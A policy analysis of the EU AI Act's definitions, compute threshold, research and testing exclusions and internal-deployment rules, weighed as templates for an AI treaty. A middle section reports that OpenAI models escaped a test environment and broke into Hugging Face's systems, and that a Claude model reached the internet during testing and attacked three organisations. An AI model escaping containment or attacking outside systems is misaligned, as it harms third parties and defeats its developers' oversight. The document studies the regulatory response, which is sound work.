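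Negotiators eventually defined a general-purpose model by what it can do, whatever its maker intended. It must be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", mainly those with "high-impact capabilities". Under *Article 51*, officials presume that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The example run would pass that threshold on its third day.

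A developer can contest the presumption but has the burden of proof. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model meets the condition or when "it becomes known that it will be met". A company that has planned a 90-day run would know before the run started that the model would meet the condition. With the notice, the developer may offer "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception "due to its specific characteristics". If the arguments fall short, the Commission must reject them.

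According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), arguments against the presumption have to concern the model's capabilities, so a company couldn't rebut it by promising to sell only office assistants. The Commission can also designate smaller models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the criteria, which include a model's autonomy and whether it handles data such as "biological sequences". The small research model would exceed the limit anyway, and a still smaller one might be designated because of its autonomy. The biology model might fall outside the rules because it does too few kinds of task to be general-purpose.

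The Act has two weaknesses as a template for a treaty. First, under Article 3, a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the best general-purpose models. That standard rises as those models improve, so an older model could fall below it while remaining just as good at AI research. Second, the duties are to assess and reduce risks, so a company that meets them can keep training larger models.

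### Three exclusions, two of them for research

The EU AI Act's *Article 2* excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", which a treaty between rival states could hardly copy. Paragraph 6 excludes models and systems that a developer has built and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Paragraph 8 excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service, but this exclusion does not cover testing in "real world conditions".

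*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines whether the Act applies when a company uses a model only in-house. The text doesn't settle this, but Pistillo finds several ways the Act could apply. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union", and the Commission's guidelines count a model used for internal processes as being on the market. On this reading, the Act could apply when an engineer in the EU uses the office assistant on June 16 to improve training code. The company could not rely on paragraph 6, because it also sells the assistant, so research is not the assistant's sole purpose. The company could try to keep the work outside Europe, but Pistillo thinks the Act might still apply if staff in the EU used the results.

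*Recital 97*, on Mishcon de Reya's site, is an explanatory note at the front of an EU law. It exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service and don't affect anyone's rights. But under the next sentence, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

The safety run is harder to classify because the answer depends on what "scientific" means. Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals law, which treats research as scientific if it uses less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions. Research aimed at developing a product has no such limit but gets less generous treatment. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be scientific, while finding ways to get more work out of AI chips would be product research.

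Pistillo sees two problems with the analogy. Some pure science is done on an enormous scale, as at CERN's particle collider, and research that produces general knowledge may later help to train better models, as happens in the safety run. If scientific research lost its exemption whenever its results proved useful, few developers could rely on the exemption.

Researchers outside the large companies complain that the exclusions are too narrow. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that in many cases the exceptions don't suit how AI researchers work. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny*, which summarises a 2026 paper by Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, reports that the vagueness of "sole purpose" and of real-world testing creates potential loopholes, but that a strict reading could obstruct legitimate research.

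Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, would require anyone who trains a model to define its purpose. They worry, for example, that an insurer might score customers with a model trained on data that patients had given for medical research. Their rule would make such reuse a violation. It would also be a violation if a model declared as an office assistant started doing AI research. The rule suits models with one job, but the office assistant's company could declare the purpose as "office work, including software", which would allow almost anything.

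### The dispute over OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests

The exclusion for testing became a practical question in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On August 2, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide sales. According to The Next Web, the unit responsible had 36 people.

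Both companies gave the office documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews reporting recounted in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's first requests concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act even covers models that escape from a test.

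Some lawyers think it doesn't, because both incidents happened during testing, which paragraph 8 excludes by name. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking argue the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. As of December 6, the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that it was "currently assessing the replies" from both companies.

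On a literal reading, the sentence about real-world testing may not cover these escapes, even though the models attacked real organisations. The Act defines such testing as trying out a system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory, and neither company intended its model to leave the test environment. On that reading, the outcome would depend on the company's intention.

The Commission would have a stronger argument if staff had already been using the same models for ordinary work. On Pistillo's reading, the company would then have put them into service, and paragraph 8 would no longer apply. Officials could use account records to find when that use began, without judging anyone's motives. It can begin long before release. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. At METR's latest doubling time, models' time horizons more than triple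 in six months.

The Act is also less clear about who must prove that the research exclusion applies. A developer that contests the 10^25 presumption must make its case, but Article 2 contains no similar rule for a company that claims the exclusion. A treaty could avoid this dispute by requiring the developer to register each test in advance, with an end date, and by treating any unregistered use as ordinary use.

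### Which combination for which aim

Governments that want different things from a treaty would combine the rules differently.

| Aim | Combination | What developers disclose | What people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Declarations above a size limit, then a capability test, with no limits on use | Sites, chip counts, the timing of runs, and access for testers | Little, apart from some delay |
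| A cap on ability | A low ceiling on size, backed by a capability test with a safety margin | Nearly all chip time, and a version of the model without refusals | Better general products, including coding tools |
| Protection of commercial services | Declarations and a capability test, then limits on unsupervised AI research | Instructions, replies and code changes, for as long as the weights exist | Cheaper and better products that automated research would have brought sooner |

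Early warning is the least demanding aim, and the EU AI Act comes closest to it. If the company in the example declared its run before March 1, a rival would have at least 107 days' notice before the assistant began doing AI research on June 16. The rival could use that time to ask questions or speed up its own work, though speeding up would also be a drawback. This combination would not stop the diverted run.

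A cap on ability would do the most to prevent automated research, but it would also deprive the public of the most benefit. A narrow exemption is most useful in this combination, because a ceiling on size would stop the biology model before anyone could test it. The model's developer could prove in advance that the training data consisted only of biological sequences, and inspectors could check samples during the run. The developers of the product run have no comparable proof, so they would lose their assistant.

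Protecting commercial services would be the most attractive aim for AI companies, since they could keep selling their best models. But inspectors would have to examine samples of how people use those models, which at most sites would include customers' work. For example, a bank's request that a model speed up its loan program might appear in a sample. Companies would also have to slow their research to the pace at which people can approve experiments, and each would want to know that its foreign competitors were doing the same.
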